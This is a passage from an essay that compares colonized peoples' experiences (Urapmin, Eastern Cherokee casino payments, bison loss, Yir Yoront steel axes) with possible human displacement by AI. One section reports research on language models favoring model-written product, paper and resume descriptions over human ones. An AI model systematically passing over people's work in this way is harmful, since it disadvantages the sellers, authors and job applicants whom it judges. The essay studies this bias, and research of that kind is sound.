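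If Mosko is right, the Urapmin may not have needed to despise their culture before adopting a religion that resembled it. The Spirit disko fits his account fairly well, since during it the Holy Spirit enters a person and sins leave.

In *Melanesia, christianity, and cultural change* (2010), Robbins replied that Mosko overlooks how many people in the region see conversion as the start of a new era. As the Urapmin put it, "Before is before, and now is now." Converts may exaggerate how much they have changed, so what they stopped doing is better evidence than what they say. The Urapmin no longer had men's houses or held initiations, so the break in their ritual life was real. But Robbins also found that they still gardened, shared food and formed relationships much as before. Mosko's argument therefore casts more doubt on humiliation as the cause than on the loss itself.

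### Contempt from something with no attitude

The Urapmin rarely met the people whose standard they adopted, but missionaries taught their children and probably did not think well of the old religion. A machine, however, can outperform people without having any opinion of them. When the program AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, he had no contemptuous opponent to resent.

People could still go through the same steps as the Urapmin. They could compare their work with a machine's, decide that they were inferior and start to judge everything they did by what the machine does well. They might even find this judgment harder to resist than an insult, because a machine's better results are harder to dismiss as prejudice.

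The Urapmin also had a way to recover their standing. They joined the new religion, taught it to others and came to see a people far to the west as less modern and less Christian than themselves. Someone who learns to use AI well can likewise get ahead of other people, but humanity as a whole can't get ahead of AI that way.

AI systems might also treat people as inferior in practice by passing over their work. Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *AI–AI bias*, tested whether language models prefer text written by language models. They collected human descriptions of 109 products, 100 scientific papers and 250 films, and had five models write their own versions. The same models then compared a human description with a model-written one of the same item, in both orders, and chose which product to recommend, which paper to include in a literature review or which film to buy.

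Models might write better descriptions. To check this, the researchers also asked human research assistants to choose between the descriptions, without telling them which ones were model-written. The researchers counted as bias only the amount by which models chose model-written text more often than the humans did.

| Item and writer of the model's version | People who chose the model's version | Models that chose it |
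|---|---|---|
| Products, GPT-4 | 36% | 89% |
| Papers, GPT-4 | 61% | 78% |
| Films, GPT-4 | 58% | 70% |
| Products, GPT-3.5 | 29% | 66% |
| Papers, GPT-3.5 | 49% | 60% |
| Films, GPT-3.5 | 57% | 56% |

The gap is very large for products, moderate for papers and absent for films described by GPT-3.5. The human comparison is weak because it relies on only 13 research assistants, six for each kind of item. Some models also tended to choose whichever item came first. Llama 3.1 chose the first product 73 percent of the time. Showing each pair in both orders keeps this tendency from favoring either writer, but it can hide part of a real preference.

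In a published letter, Yu and colleagues suggested that the models might simply be responding to effective writing. Kulveit, Laurito and colleagues answered in *Reply to Yu et al* (2025) that the human judges did not share the models' preferences. They described text that works better only on AI systems as an example of the risk they had set out to study. They suspect a halo effect, in which a model takes an AI-like style as a sign that the product itself is better.

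*A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (Żatuchin, 2026), a re-analysis, confirmed the main result and tested whether each model favored its own writing in particular. Across 21,828 valid choices, models chose their own text only 1.9 percentage points more often than expected, which could easily be chance. A preference of five points would almost certainly have shown up in the data. Żatuchin runs a company that measures how AI systems describe brands, so he has a commercial interest in the answer, but the counts are public. *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (Xu, Li and Jiang, 2025) did find signs of self-preference in hiring. According to the Robert H. Smith School of Business (2026), this work indicates that models may systematically favor resumes they wrote.

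The five models in the first experiment all date from 2024 or earlier, so newer ones may behave differently. If the preference persists, people will have a reason to let AI rewrite whatever they submit to an AI system, at a cost that Laurito and colleagues call a "gate tax". These people would adopt an outside standard, as the Urapmin did, but wouldn't have to believe in it. The research assistants chose the human product descriptions more often than the models did, so a seller could pay for AI prose and still think human prose is better.

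### Does worth depend on being best?

Contempt could also come from people who want AI to take humanity's place. Richard Sutton, a computer scientist who helped found reinforcement learning (training machines by reward), argued in a 2023 talk called *AI Succession* that people should prepare for AI to succeed them instead of resisting it. The roboticist Hans Moravec had earlier described intelligent machines as humanity's children. People can hold this view without contempt, since parents can be proud of children who surpass them, but they may come to see human ways of life as an early stage that has served its purpose, much as the Urapmin see the ways of their ancestors.

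Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, argued in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) that a task doesn't become meaningless just because an AI could do it better, since most people aren't the best in the world at anything and don't seem to mind. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), he wrote that society would have to separate people's self-worth from the economic value they produce. Amodei has an obvious interest in a hopeful answer, but his observation about ordinary life is right. An amateur pianist usually knows that professionals play better and still enjoys playing.

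The Urapmin case suggests a limit to this argument. The Urapmin had lived with a ranking of peoples for generations, but Robbins dates their humiliation to when their neighbors stopped taking part in the rituals in which the Urapmin specialized. They lost rank and also a role that mattered to other people. Most people who aren't the best at their work are still useful to someone, as an average cook is to a hungry family. Amodei's argument may comfort people whom AI merely outperforms, but it offers less to people whose work nobody needs any longer.

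## Casino payments to the Eastern Cherokee, what income restores

People whose work is no longer needed could still have an income if AI firms or governments shared the profits of automation. Unlike colonized peoples, they would not then be dispossessed. Poverty alone may explain much of the despair among colonized peoples. If so, money should relieve it even though their old way of life is gone. Casino payments sharply raised the incomes of the Eastern Cherokee long after colonizers had taken most of their land, and researchers happened to be interviewing the tribe's children at the time.

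The Eastern Band of Cherokee Indians lives in the mountains of western North Carolina. Most of its members descend from Cherokees who avoided the forced removal of their nation to the west in the 1830s. The tribe opened a casino in the mid-1990s and pays half of the profits to its members in equal shares, regardless of age or employment. It holds children's shares in a trust fund. The first payment, in 1995, was $575 a person, according to *Eastern Cherokee per capita payouts up 12 percent* (2006). By 2012 each member received slightly more than $7,000 a year, according to *Eastern Cherokee gaming per capita payment was about $7K* (2012).

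### What changed for the children

The Great Smoky Mountains Study began in 1993 with 1,420 children aged 9, 11 and 13. About 350 were American Indian and most of the others were white. Interviewers asked the children and their parents about psychiatric symptoms every year, so E. Jane Costello of Duke University and her colleagues had records for four years before the casino opened and four years after.

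Poor children have more psychiatric problems on average. Poverty may cause these problems, or mental illness in a family may keep it poor. The casino helped separate these explanations because every tribal member received casino payments, healthy or not. In *Relationships between poverty and psychopathology* (2003), Costello and her colleagues divided the children into three groups according to their families' poverty. The new income moved 14 percent of the families out of poverty, while 53 percent stayed poor and 32 percent had never been poor.

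Before the casino opened, children whose families would soon leave poverty averaged 4.28 symptoms, about as many as the children who stayed poor (4.38) and far more than those who had never been poor (2.75). Afterwards, the average for children whose families left poverty fell to 2.90, according to *The public health effects of interventions similar to basic income* (Gibson, Hearty and Craig, 2020), a review of the evidence on regular, unconditional payments. The children who stayed poor still had many symptoms.

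After the payments began, the children broke rules and defied adults less often, but they were as anxious and depressed as before. More money made no difference to children who had never been poor, according to Duke Health's *Relief of Poverty Linked to Improvement in Some Childhood Psychiatric Symptoms*. Parents worked as many hours as before but felt less pressed for time, which may have helped them supervise their teenagers more closely.

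Anxiety and depression are closer to despair than bad behavior is, so the result is some evidence that money doesn't prevent despair. The evidence is weak, though, because the American Indian children had little depression to relieve. Before the casino opened, they averaged 0.65 depressive symptoms, compared with 0.78 among the other children. They were also young, and depression often begins later.

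A randomized trial of Family Rewards, a New York City program that paid poor families for things like using health care and taking part in education, showed the same split between behavior and mood. Jaffee, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Annual Research Review*, report that teenagers in the program were less aggressive and used less alcohol and marijuana than a control group, but were no less depressed or anxious.

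### The same people as adults

By their early twenties, the American Indian participants had fewer alcohol and cannabis disorders than their neighbors, but their mood had still not clearly improved. The review *Preventing depression in high-income countries* reports no significant difference in depression or anxiety ten years after the casino opened.

The economist Randall Akee and his co-authors used the same study to examine schooling and crime. As Gibson and colleagues summarize the results, children from poor families that received payments stayed in education about a year longer, while children from better-off families did not. Recipients were 22 percent less likely to be arrested at 16 or 17, and fewer had sold drugs by 21. Their parents also had fewer arrests.

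The trust fund complicates the result on schooling. The tribe held each child's money until graduation, so students who finished school got a large check sooner. If the check alone explained the result, better-off children should have stayed in school longer too, although many of them would probably have graduated anyway.

A difference in mood first appeared in the most recent follow-up. *Long-term Outcomes of Childhood Family Income Supplements on Adult Functioning* (Copeland, Tong and colleagues, 2022) used interviews with 1,266 participants at ages 25 and 30. It adjusted for differences between the groups before the casino opened, including family income and early symptoms. The table shows the average number of symptoms before adjustment.

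| Symptoms | Families received payments | Families did not |
|---|---|---|
| Anxiety, before the casino | 0.89 | 0.98 |
| Anxiety, at 25 or 30 | 0.58 | 1.94 |
| Depression, before the casino | 0.65 | 0.78 |
| Depression, at 25 or 30 | 0.76 | 1.57 |
| Alcohol problems, at 25 or 30 | 0.40 | 0.48 |

After adjustment, people whose families had received payments had a third as many anxiety symptoms as their neighbors and half as many depressive symptoms. They were also healthier and managed better financially. But they had about as many alcohol symptoms as their neighbors, and their social relationships were no better.

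The adult interviews worked differently from the childhood ones, so the table shows that a gap opened between the two groups, but not whether either group got better or worse over time. The gap may have opened partly because the neighbors got worse. Copeland and colleagues note that despair increased in nearby Appalachian communities that were struggling economically, and that the casino may have protected the Cherokee from the same decline.

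The study's best argument that the money itself helped is that people whose families received more of it did better. The youngest participants lived at home for about six years of payments and the oldest for only two. A household with two American Indian parents received around $10,000 a year, twice as much as a household with one. But the tribe was also spending casino profits on health care, education and housing during those years, so the youngest participants had more years of that spending too. The households that received twice as much also had two parents, unlike some of the others. The analysis also counts everyone outside the tribe as having received nothing, so the link between more money and better outcomes partly repeats the comparison between American Indians and their neighbors.

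Some of the benefit may have reached the next generation. Bruckner, Bustos and colleagues (2024), in *Intergenerational effects of a casino-funded family transfer program on educational outcomes*, examined third-grade test scores in three counties around the reservation. American Indian children whose mothers had grown up with ten more years of payments were ahead by roughly half a school year of learning. Their scores had not risen, but they held up better than those of other children in the area, which were falling.

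### Deaths when the money arrived

The payments may also have caused deaths. An earlier study led by Tim Bruckner found that the risk of accidental death among the Eastern Cherokee was 2.6 times as high in the months when payments arrived. Gibson and colleagues report that half of these deaths involved motor vehicles. Local people said in interviews that some young people spent their first large check, at 18, on cars, alcohol and drugs.

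Cash doesn't seem to have this effect everywhere. Alaska pays nearly every resident a yearly dividend from its oil wealth, all on one day. Steedle, Pickett and colleagues (2026), in *Cash transfers do not increase traumatic injury and mortality*, examined 43,170 deaths and 36,556 serious injuries over eleven years and found no rise in the week or month after the payment. Their method detected the known increases on New Year's Day and the Fourth of July, so it should have detected a large effect. But the Alaskan payment averaged $1,500, far less than a young Cherokee could receive from the trust fund after years of saving. A rise among a small group of young people could also be too small to show up in the statewide figures.

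The size of the first check is therefore a plausible cause, and the tribe can change it. *Eastern Band teaches teenagers how to manage gaming payment* describes how the tribe made financial training compulsory for teenagers. The tribe later divided the trust money into payments at ages 18, 20, 22, 24 and 25. In April 2026 the Tribal Council changed the schedule again so that members can ask for money every year from age 18, according to the tribe's own summary (EBCI 2026). At 18 and 19 they generally still need a high school qualification, and they have to complete a financial course.

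### Income from a business the tribe owns

The tribe's control over the money makes it hard to apply these results to AI. Tribal members received the payments as owners. They elect the council that sets the rules and benefit from the half of the profits that the tribe keeps. In April 2026 a second tribal business, which sells cannabis, began paying a yearly dividend. The Cherokee One Feather's *Growing and growing* (2026) reported that the company described its work as a way to "strengthen our sovereignty". Pride in a successful business, or a say in running it, may have helped people as much as the cash did.

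The casino also brought jobs. Lumpy Lambert, a tribal member, retired in 2026 after 29 years with the casinos, according to The Cherokee One Feather's *It's been a great ride* (2026). In the World Bank's *Build a casino to help understand the consequences of poverty*, the economist Jed Friedman pointed out that the children might have improved because their parents found jobs and felt better, and that the payments might have added little.

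Two findings weaken these objections, at least for the children's behavior. Akee and his co-authors found no change in the share of mothers or fathers in the labor force, so new jobs probably don't explain much, although some parents may have moved to better ones. Costello and her colleagues found similar improvements among non-Indian children whose families left poverty in the same years without owning any part of a casino, so leaving poverty seems to have helped children even without such ownership.

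The lower anxiety and depression among adults are harder to attribute to the money alone, because no comparison with a similar group of non-Indians supports that result. By then the Cherokee had also spent about twenty years as part-owners of the casino, the largest source of their new income, with jobs and better services nearby.

An AI dividend could come without the ownership or the jobs, leaving its recipients in relative disempowerment, comfortable but with no say in whether the payments continue. The Eastern Cherokee, a people with a history of colonization, gained income and more control over their own affairs together, so their case can't show what income does for people who are losing control.

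### Would a guaranteed income prevent despair?

Supporters of a basic income, a regular payment to everyone without conditions, expect it to reduce stress and to help if automation causes mass unemployment. Critics worry that people will stop working and become dependent. Gibson and colleagues found 27 studies of nine similar schemes, none of which was a full basic income.

In the 1970s, experiments in the United States and Canada topped up the incomes of poor families for several years. Researchers in New Jersey asked recipients about happiness, self-esteem, the feeling of having nothing to do, and anomie (the loss of shared standards that Lynge blamed for suicides among young Greenlanders). The payments changed none of these. In Dauphin, a small Canadian town where anyone with a low enough income was eligible, hospital admissions were 8.5 percent lower than in a comparison group, mostly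 because fewer people came in with injuries or mental health problems.

A guaranteed income therefore doesn't seem to make people's lives feel empty, and it sometimes improves their mental health. But most recipients kept working, and husbands in these experiments reduced their hours by between 1 and 9 percent. People displaced by AI might have a guaranteed income but no job.

Studies of whole populations give less reason to expect that income prevents despair. Native Americans die from suicide, drugs and alcohol two to four times as often as white Americans. Charette and Goodman-Bacon (2023), in *"Deaths of despair" and economic opportunity*, found that these deaths, taken together, were unrelated to local economic conditions. Money could still help, since a prosperous county can contain many poor families. In Finland, Sariaslan, Mikkonen and colleagues (2021), in *No causal associations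 between childhood family income and subsequent psychiatric disorders*, studied more than 650,000 people and their siblings and concluded that low family income in childhood did not cause later psychiatric disorders. But Finland has a strong welfare state, and a poor family there was probably less desperate than one in North Carolina in the 1990s.

The best direct comparison between money and work comes from a study of Rohingya refugees, who lost nearly everything when they fled ethnic cleansing in Myanmar in 2017. Many live in camps in Bangladesh, where they may not legally work. In *The Psychosocial Value of Employment*, Hussam, Kelley and colleagues (2022) randomly divided 745 of them into three groups for two months. One group got a part-time job walking around their part of the camp and tallying their neighbors' activities. Another got the same amount of money without the job, and the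 third got only a small fee for answering surveys.

The job improved a combined measure of depression, stress, self-worth and similar feelings by 0.21 units. Money alone improved it by 0.06, which could be chance. Near the end of the two months, 69 percent of the workers said they would work another week for no pay. Most of them still chose the unpaid work over an easier activity that paid about $2.50, roughly a typical participant's savings.

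Hussam and colleagues found that workers felt more valuable to their families, but found little evidence that the benefit came from having company or serving the community. They warn that the result may not hold elsewhere, because the refugees were socially conservative, forcibly displaced and mostly short of work, and the job was light and part-time. Someone with a good income, friends and a free choice of hobbies might miss a job much less. Still, the result is a serious problem for the idea that a check could replace everything people get from work.

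A guaranteed income would most plausibly protect the children of displaced workers. If it kept their families out of poverty, fewer children would get into trouble or leave school early, and their parents would worry less about money. It might also prevent some depression in adults, but the casino studies can't separate the effect of the income from the effects of jobs and tribal control. The studies did not measure whether the Cherokee found their lives meaningful, and the money did not replace any role that people had lost.

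The Rohingya trial suggests that governments could add jobs to the payments, even jobs created mainly for the workers' benefit. But somebody wanted the neighbors counted, and the work lasted two months, among people who had almost nothing else to do. No trial has tested whether such a job would still make people feel valuable after twenty years, when everyone knew a machine could do it better.

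## The end of the bison on the Great Plains, fast and slow loss

Slow displacement by AI would at least give people time to find new roles and prepare their children for a different kind of life. Greenland can't show how much that time would help, because most people there went through the change within a few decades. Among the peoples who lived off the bison, some lost the animals over several generations and others in little more than ten years. *The Slaughter of the Bison and Reversal of Fortunes* (Feir, Gillezeau and Jones, 2019) compares these peoples with one another. Colonizers took over the land of all these peoples, so this comes closer to isolating the effect of speed than comparing them with people who never lived under colonial rule.

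Between ten and thirty million bison once lived in North America. In the east, hunting, drought and competition from settlers' cattle slowly thinned the herds. About eight million bison remained in 1870. The next year, tanners in England and Germany learned to make bison hides into leather they could sell, and hide hunters flooded the plains. In 1875, traders shipped an estimated one million hides to England and France. US Army commanders also encouraged their soldiers to shoot bison, because they believed that Native people would not settle on reservations while they could still hunt the herds. By 1883 the last wild herds were gone.

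Hardly anyone expected the bison to disappear so quickly. In the late 1860s several nations gave up large areas of land in treaties that promised them, among other things, the exclusive right to hunt the herds. In 1878 a group of Comanche men left their reservation to hunt. According to an account by the writer S. C. Gwynne that Feir and colleagues quote, the men knew that hide hunters had killed a great many animals but never doubted that some herds were left. They found only carcasses and bleached bones. Within a few years, hungry communities were eating their horses and even old clothing.

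### Measuring speed from old maps

In 1889 William Hornaday, working for the Smithsonian Institution, published maps of where bison had lived in 1730, in 1870 and in 1889. Feir and colleagues laid these over a map of the nations' ancestral territories and calculated each nation's slow loss and fast loss. Slow loss is the share of a nation's land from which the bison disappeared between 1730 and 1870, and fast loss is the share from which they disappeared between 1870 and 1889. For example, if bison lived on all of a nation's land in 1730, on 30 percent of it in 1870 and on none of it in 1889, its slow loss is 70 percent and its fast loss is 30 percent.

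The maps show where bison lived, which is only a rough guide to who depended on them. The Mandan, in what is now North Dakota, lived mainly by farming, but the method counts them as fully dependent on bison because the animals lived all around them. Feir and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis using anthropologists' accounts of how much each people relied on bison, and found a similar pattern.

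Nobody recorded Native Americans' incomes in the 1870s, so the economists used height, which partly reflects how well people ate as children. Between 1888 and 1903 a team under the anthropologist Franz Boas measured more than 15,000 Native Americans and noted their age, sex and nation. The main analysis in the working paper covers about 8,800 men and boys.

Simply comparing average heights would mislead, because some nations were taller than others before the slaughter, and because heights can change everywhere at once for unrelated reasons. The economists used difference-in-differences, which compares changes in height instead of the heights themselves. The numbers in this example are invented.

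| Nation | Born before the slaughter | Born after it | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lost the bison fast | 172 cm | 166 cm | −6 cm |
| Lost the bison slowly | 170 cm | 169 cm | −1 cm |

People in the first nation became 6 cm shorter and people in the second became 1 cm shorter, so the estimated effect of fast loss is the 5 cm difference. This estimate is correct only if heights in both nations would have changed by the same amount without the fast loss. Nobody can test that directly, but Feir and colleagues found that heights in the groups they compared had followed similar trends before 1870. They also adjusted for age, since many people in the sample were still growing.

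### What the first version found

In the 2019 working paper, heights in nations that lost the bison fast fell by 5 to 9 cm relative to nations that lost them slowly. The drop appears among people born after 1886. The economists chose that year because the last big hunts took place around 1882 and pemmican, a mixture of dried bison meat, fat and berries, keeps for about three years. The 9 cm estimate, which is for people aged 5 to 35, fell to 4.6 cm and could have been due to chance once the economists accounted for railways and wars.

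Slow loss also did damage. After 1870, people in slow-loss nations lost about 2 cm of height relative to other Native Americans. But around 1900, mothers in these nations had lost about the same share of their children as mothers in nations that had never relied on bison, while mothers in fast-loss nations had lost about ten more of every hundred.

The effects on income lasted more than a century. In 2000, reservation incomes were about 20 percent lower for nations that had lost the bison slowly, and about 40 percent lower for those that had lost them quickly, than for peoples who had never relied on bison. But the gap between fast and slow loss is uncertain. When the economists compared only nations that had relied on bison, and controlled for factors such as wars, forced moves and nearby incomes, the fast-loss nations had about $1,550 less income per person, a difference that could be due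 to chance. In Canada they found no large difference between fast and slow loss, probably because the speed varied too little there.

Suicide is the only direct evidence of despair in the study. Using death records from 1988, Feir and colleagues found more suicides on the reservations of fast-loss nations than on those of slow-loss nations or peoples who had never relied on bison. Suicides were not clearly higher among slow-loss nations than among peoples who had never relied on bison. The records cover only that year, and the estimated effect of fast loss is less than one additional suicide per reservation. Deaths from alcohol showed no clear difference.

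### What the published version kept

Feir, Gillezeau and Jones (2023) heavily revised the paper under the same title, and The Review of Economic Studies printed it in 2024. In this version, they compare 23 nations that had relied on bison for food and lived in the area of the fast slaughter with 106 nations that had never relied on bison. The main text no longer compares fast loss with slow loss.

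| Outcome | Working paper, 2019 | Published version, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Height | 5 to 9 cm lost after fast loss, relative to slow loss | 2 to 3 cm lost, relative to nations never reliant on bison |
| Child mortality | About 10 points higher after fast loss, little different after slow loss | 16 points higher |
| Men reporting an occupation in 1900 | No comparable figure | 19 points lower |
| Income per person | About 20% lower after slow loss and 40% after fast loss, in 2000 | 25% lower, 1945–2019 |
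| Suicides in 1988 | Higher after fast loss | Not in the main text |
| Recovery where people had farmed before | Nearly complete by 2000 | Not in the main text |

The published figures are firmer evidence that losing the bison did lasting harm. The nations that went through the slaughter had been among the tallest people in the world, about 2.7 cm taller than the others, and they lost nearly all of that advantage. The income gap is about $3,100 per person per year in 2010 dollars and showed no sign of closing between 1945 and 2019. It remained when the economists controlled for land quality, tribal self-government and the Dawes Act, an 1887 law that broke up reservations into individual plots.

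Some of these numbers depend on choices in the analysis. The 16-point figure for child mortality applies to mothers born after the slaughter began, but for a wider group of mothers it is 10 points. In an intermediate version, Feir, Gillezeau and Jones (2022) put the gap in occupations at 29.7 points and the gap in income at 28 percent.

The height results in the two versions are hard to reconcile. Slow-loss nations had already lost most of their bison by 1870, so bison loss should have had little effect on their heights after 1886. Comparing fast-loss nations with slow-loss nations should therefore give about the same result as comparing fast-loss nations with peoples who had never relied on bison. But the first comparison gave a height loss at least twice as large, so the smaller published figure is safer. The method also misses any harm that slow loss did to generations born before the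 people in Boas's sample.

Authors may drop a result to save space or because it is weak. But the comparison between fast and slow loss, the part of the study that matters most for AI, comes from the version that received less scrutiny.

### Why recovery was so slow

In the working paper, farming made the greatest difference. Feir and colleagues measured it with an index of how much of its food each nation had traditionally grown. Among fast-loss nations, a long history of farming made up for as much as 90 percent of the later loss of income. The initial disaster still harmed these farming nations, and their people's heights fell about as much as in other fast-loss nations. But by 1900 and 1910 their men already held better-ranked occupations, and by 2000 their incomes had almost recovered.

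They could recover this way because farming was practically the only work that the government supported. The Bureau of Indian Affairs, the federal agency in charge of the reservations, supplied seeds and tools for crops. Many former bison hunters hated farming, and few had done it before. Cattle ranching would have suited their land and skills better, but government agents sometimes prevented it, and would-be ranchers struggled to borrow money. In 1910, men from bison nations were about eight percentage points less likely to work with livestock than white men in the same county.

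Some nations built up herds anyway, as the Northern Cheyenne did before the agent confiscated their cattle in 1914. Sebastian Braun, who directs American Indian studies at Iowa State University, objected to the working paper in the Star Tribune's *Nearly 150 years later, the buffalo slaughter hangs over American Indian wealth* (2019). He said tribes "built successful economies after that, which were then destroyed", and pointed to the breakup of reservations and the building of dams. The historian Andrew Isenberg told the newspaper that the economists had also overlooked how quickly Native Americans joined the economies of frontier towns. If Braun is right, later dispossession caused part of the income gap that Feir and colleagues attribute to the loss of the bison. Their controls for the Dawes Act address only part of this objection, because they don't cover dams or confiscated herds.

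Farming looks less helpful in the published version. By 1930, men from bison nations were about as likely as other Native men to work in farming, but 11 percentage points less likely to work in manufacturing, mining or construction. Farming gave them another livelihood, but it paid badly and the rest of the country was leaving it. This fits the earlier result if farming helped mainly those who already knew how to farm.

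Feir and colleagues argue that a lack of credit kept bison nations out of better-paid industries. Nations closer to a bank in 1870 moved into those industries more often and have higher incomes today. Among bison nations, doubling the distance to a bank was associated with incomes about 10 percent lower, but this result is only borderline significant and weakens when the economists also account for how many people lived nearby. Banks opened where business was good, so being near one may also reflect other advantages.

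People who can't find work at home often move, but Native Americans could not freely leave their reservations until Congress changed the law in 1924. At first, the change applied only to people born after that year. In the working paper, the bison nations' disadvantage in 2000 was smaller among people who lived away from Native homelands, though this difference could be due to chance. According to the published version, there was no net movement out of the counties around the bison nations' reservations even after the restrictions ended. Many people may not have wanted to leave. Those who moved to cities under a federal relocation program in the 1950s often faced new hardships and came back.

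### Harm that heights and incomes miss

Heights and incomes show how badly people ate and how poor they remained, but not whether their lives still made sense to them. *Indigenous nations still feel the devastating effects of bison's near extinction* (Woods, 2023) quotes Ervin Carlson, a member of the Blackfeet Nation in Montana, as saying that the buffalo "were everything to us". They provided food, clothing, shelter and tools, and were part of the ceremonies. A people that lost all this in ten years lost roles and rituals along with its food, and none of the study's measurements separates these losses.

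In the working paper, Feir and colleagues suggested historical trauma as one reason the harm lasted. According to this theory, a catastrophe damages the people who live through it, and their descendants inherit some of the damage as depression, suicide or violence. The suicides of 1988 fit the theory, but the economists called this evidence only suggestive. Boarding schools, poverty and confiscations in the century between the slaughter and those deaths could also have contributed.

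When the final version came out, Maggie Jones, one of the three economists, said people would expect the loss of such an important cultural and spiritual symbol to have a psychological impact. She called this "an important part of the story that this paper didn't get to tell" (Clark, 2023, *Buffalo slaughter left lasting impact on Indigenous peoples, economics study finds*). By then the team was studying the role of trauma. The research therefore provides good evidence of lasting poverty, weak evidence of despair and no evidence about loss of meaning.

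Carlson's own work suggests that some of what the bison meant has survived more than a century without wild herds. The Blackfeet keep a herd of about 800, and in 2023 he helped release bison to roam freely in the mountains. He called it the greatest success and said that many of the people who watched were deeply moved.

### Time and somewhere to go

The nations that lost the bison fast also differed in other ways from those that lost them slowly. In the eastern woodlands, where the herds disappeared slowly, bison had been scarcer to begin with, and people also hunted deer and hares. Feir and colleagues acknowledge that their measure of speed therefore partly reflects how many other sources of food a nation had. Fast loss also came with broken treaties and an army that wanted the animals gone. Slow loss may have done less damage partly because the people who went through it had other ways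 to live and faced less deliberate destruction.

The experience of the farming nations suggests that these other ways to live mattered a great deal. They lost the bison as suddenly as their neighbors and went just as hungry, but most of their income disadvantage had disappeared by 2000. They had skills that were still useful and a government willing to pay for the tools. A nation that lost the bison more slowly but had no other livelihood might have ended up worse off.

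Displacement by AI could be slow enough for workers to retire before their occupation disappears and for their children to train for another, which would spare many people the shock of losing their work in middle age. Loans or savings could also help people retrain or start a business, as credit seems to have helped some of the bison nations. But this assumes there will still be work that people can do better or more cheaply than machines. The Plains peoples lost one livelihood in a growing economy that had many others, although officials and banks kept them out of most of these. If AI could learn each new occupation as quickly as people moved into it, a slower pace would delay the loss but leave them no other work to take up. A slower pace might also make the change easier to accept one step at a time, as the Yir Yoront of northern Australia accepted steel axes.

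## Steel axes among the Yir Yoront, accepting a better tool

The Yir Yoront, an Aboriginal people of northern Queensland, gave up stone axes because they liked steel ones better. Missionaries handed out the steel axes, but nobody had to take one. In *Steel axes for stone-age Australians* (1952), the American anthropologist Lauriston Sharp predicted that the new tool would help bring down the whole culture. If he was right, people can lose a way of life through choices they make freely and for good reasons, and agreeing to each step of displacement by AI would offer little protection.

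Sharp spent 29 months between 1933 and 1935 with the Yir Yoront and neighboring peoples on the western side of Cape York Peninsula. They still hunted and gathered on their own land, which the state had made a reserve, and they could refuse steel axes. But they had no say in whether colonists came, and the colonists around them had already used force. According to the anthropologist John Taylor's *Of acts and axes* (1984), cattle drovers passing through in the 1860s reportedly shot at least 30 people who opposed them, and in the 1880s settlers took up large areas near the lower Mitchell River for cattle.

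### Who owned the axes

The stone came from quarries about 650 kilometers to the south. Men passed it north from one trading partner to the next in exchange for spears tipped with stingray spines. They traded at large ceremonies, which people attended partly for the chance to trade.

Older men controlled this trade, so they alone made and owned axes. Women, young men and children needed axes for many everyday tasks and had to borrow them from older male relatives. Kinship determined whom a person could ask, so each loan confirmed the lender's authority over the borrower. The axe also had a place in religion. The Sunlit Cloud Iguana clan had a myth about the origin of the stone axe, and only men of that clan could act it out.

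Missionaries at Mitchell River sold steel axes in their store, gave them away at festivals, and used them to pay workers and reward people they thought deserving. Women, young men and even children got axes of their own. Many older men distrusted the missionaries and went without, so they had to borrow axes from younger relatives and sometimes from women. The anthropologist Alfred Métraux notes in *The Revolution of the Ax* that people spoke of an axe as "hers" for the first time.

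Women and young men gained a new freedom, but the trading partnerships fell into disarray and men had less reason to attend the ceremonies. People also had to get used to a new kind of boss, a missionary who could give orders to everyone, whatever their age, sex or kinship. Previously, authority had been spread so widely that most people could expect to hold some during their lives.

### Sharp's prediction

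Sharp thought the steel axe threatened the religion most of all. Myths linked each clan with its totems, which were particular places, animals, objects and events. The myths described a world that had stayed the same since the beginning of time. People could fit small novelties into it, but the steel axe had no obvious place. It might belong to the Sunlit Cloud Iguana clan, which had the stone axe, or to the Ghost clan, which already had many European things among its totems. Other European goods raised the same problem.

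Sharp thought the parts of this culture depended on one another so closely that a large change in one would bring down the rest. He wrote that the steel axe was "hacking at the supports of the entire cultural system". He expected anxiety, more sorcery or apathy, and thought missionaries might then help people build a new culture. He had also found that the population was shrinking as fast in the bush as at the missions, and he did not think new diseases explained the decline.

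Métraux relied on Sharp's account but repeated the prediction as if it had already come true. He wrote that the tribe was declining and its totemic system had decayed.

### What Taylor found

In 1968 Taylor, then a doctoral student, began fieldwork at Edward River, a settlement of about 280 people that Anglican missionaries had founded thirty years earlier. The church had handed the settlement over to the state government in 1967, and by the time Taylor arrived, attendance at services had dropped sharply. Church records still gave the impression that Christianity had replaced the old religion, since the missionaries had baptized some 270 people and 25 of the 53 recognized couples had married in church.

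In *Goods and Gods*, Taylor reports that totemic beliefs remained strong. Adults and children could name their main totems without hesitation, and he could match some of the sites they showed him to Sharp's maps. Men still owned the axes, and women still had to borrow them.

People had also made new myths to explain white people. In one, God tried to teach the ancestors to read and write. They found it too hard and gave back the pencils, books and guns, and God told them to keep their spears and live by hunting. In another, two brothers set fire to a huge grass hut full of sleeping people. Those who jumped out first, unburned, became white people, and the others became different peoples according to how badly they were burned. Taylor thinks somebody added these few lines, which explain the origin of all the world's races, to an older myth that makes sense without them.

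People did not need a myth for each European object, because they assumed that Europeans had their own "stories" for them. In 1971 a friend from Edward River visited Taylor in Brisbane and doubted that anyone could have built such tall buildings. He asked the name of the city's largest bridge and learned that it was the Story Bridge, named after a Mr. Story. He concluded, with great satisfaction, that it must have grown out of the ground like a mangrove. His beliefs could accommodate a modern city, but they gave him little idea of how the people who ran it had built it.

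The most inventive changes were in funerals. People had traditionally closed off the place where someone died, which they could not do in the middle of a village. At first they abandoned the dead person's house, since they could easily build another from palm thatch. After the government put up permanent houses, people developed a "house opening" ceremony. Relatives rush inside to weep, stamp and bang on the walls. After a feast, dancers perform scenes from the myths, including parts of the old initiation ceremonies, and another family can then move in. In a second new ceremony, people share out the dead person's belongings. They used to leave most of these to rot, but now they own things worth inheriting.

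They had given up other rituals. They held their last large initiation at the settlement in 1946. They also stopped the rites meant to keep game and plants plentiful, because the store supplied most of their food.

### Why the beliefs survived

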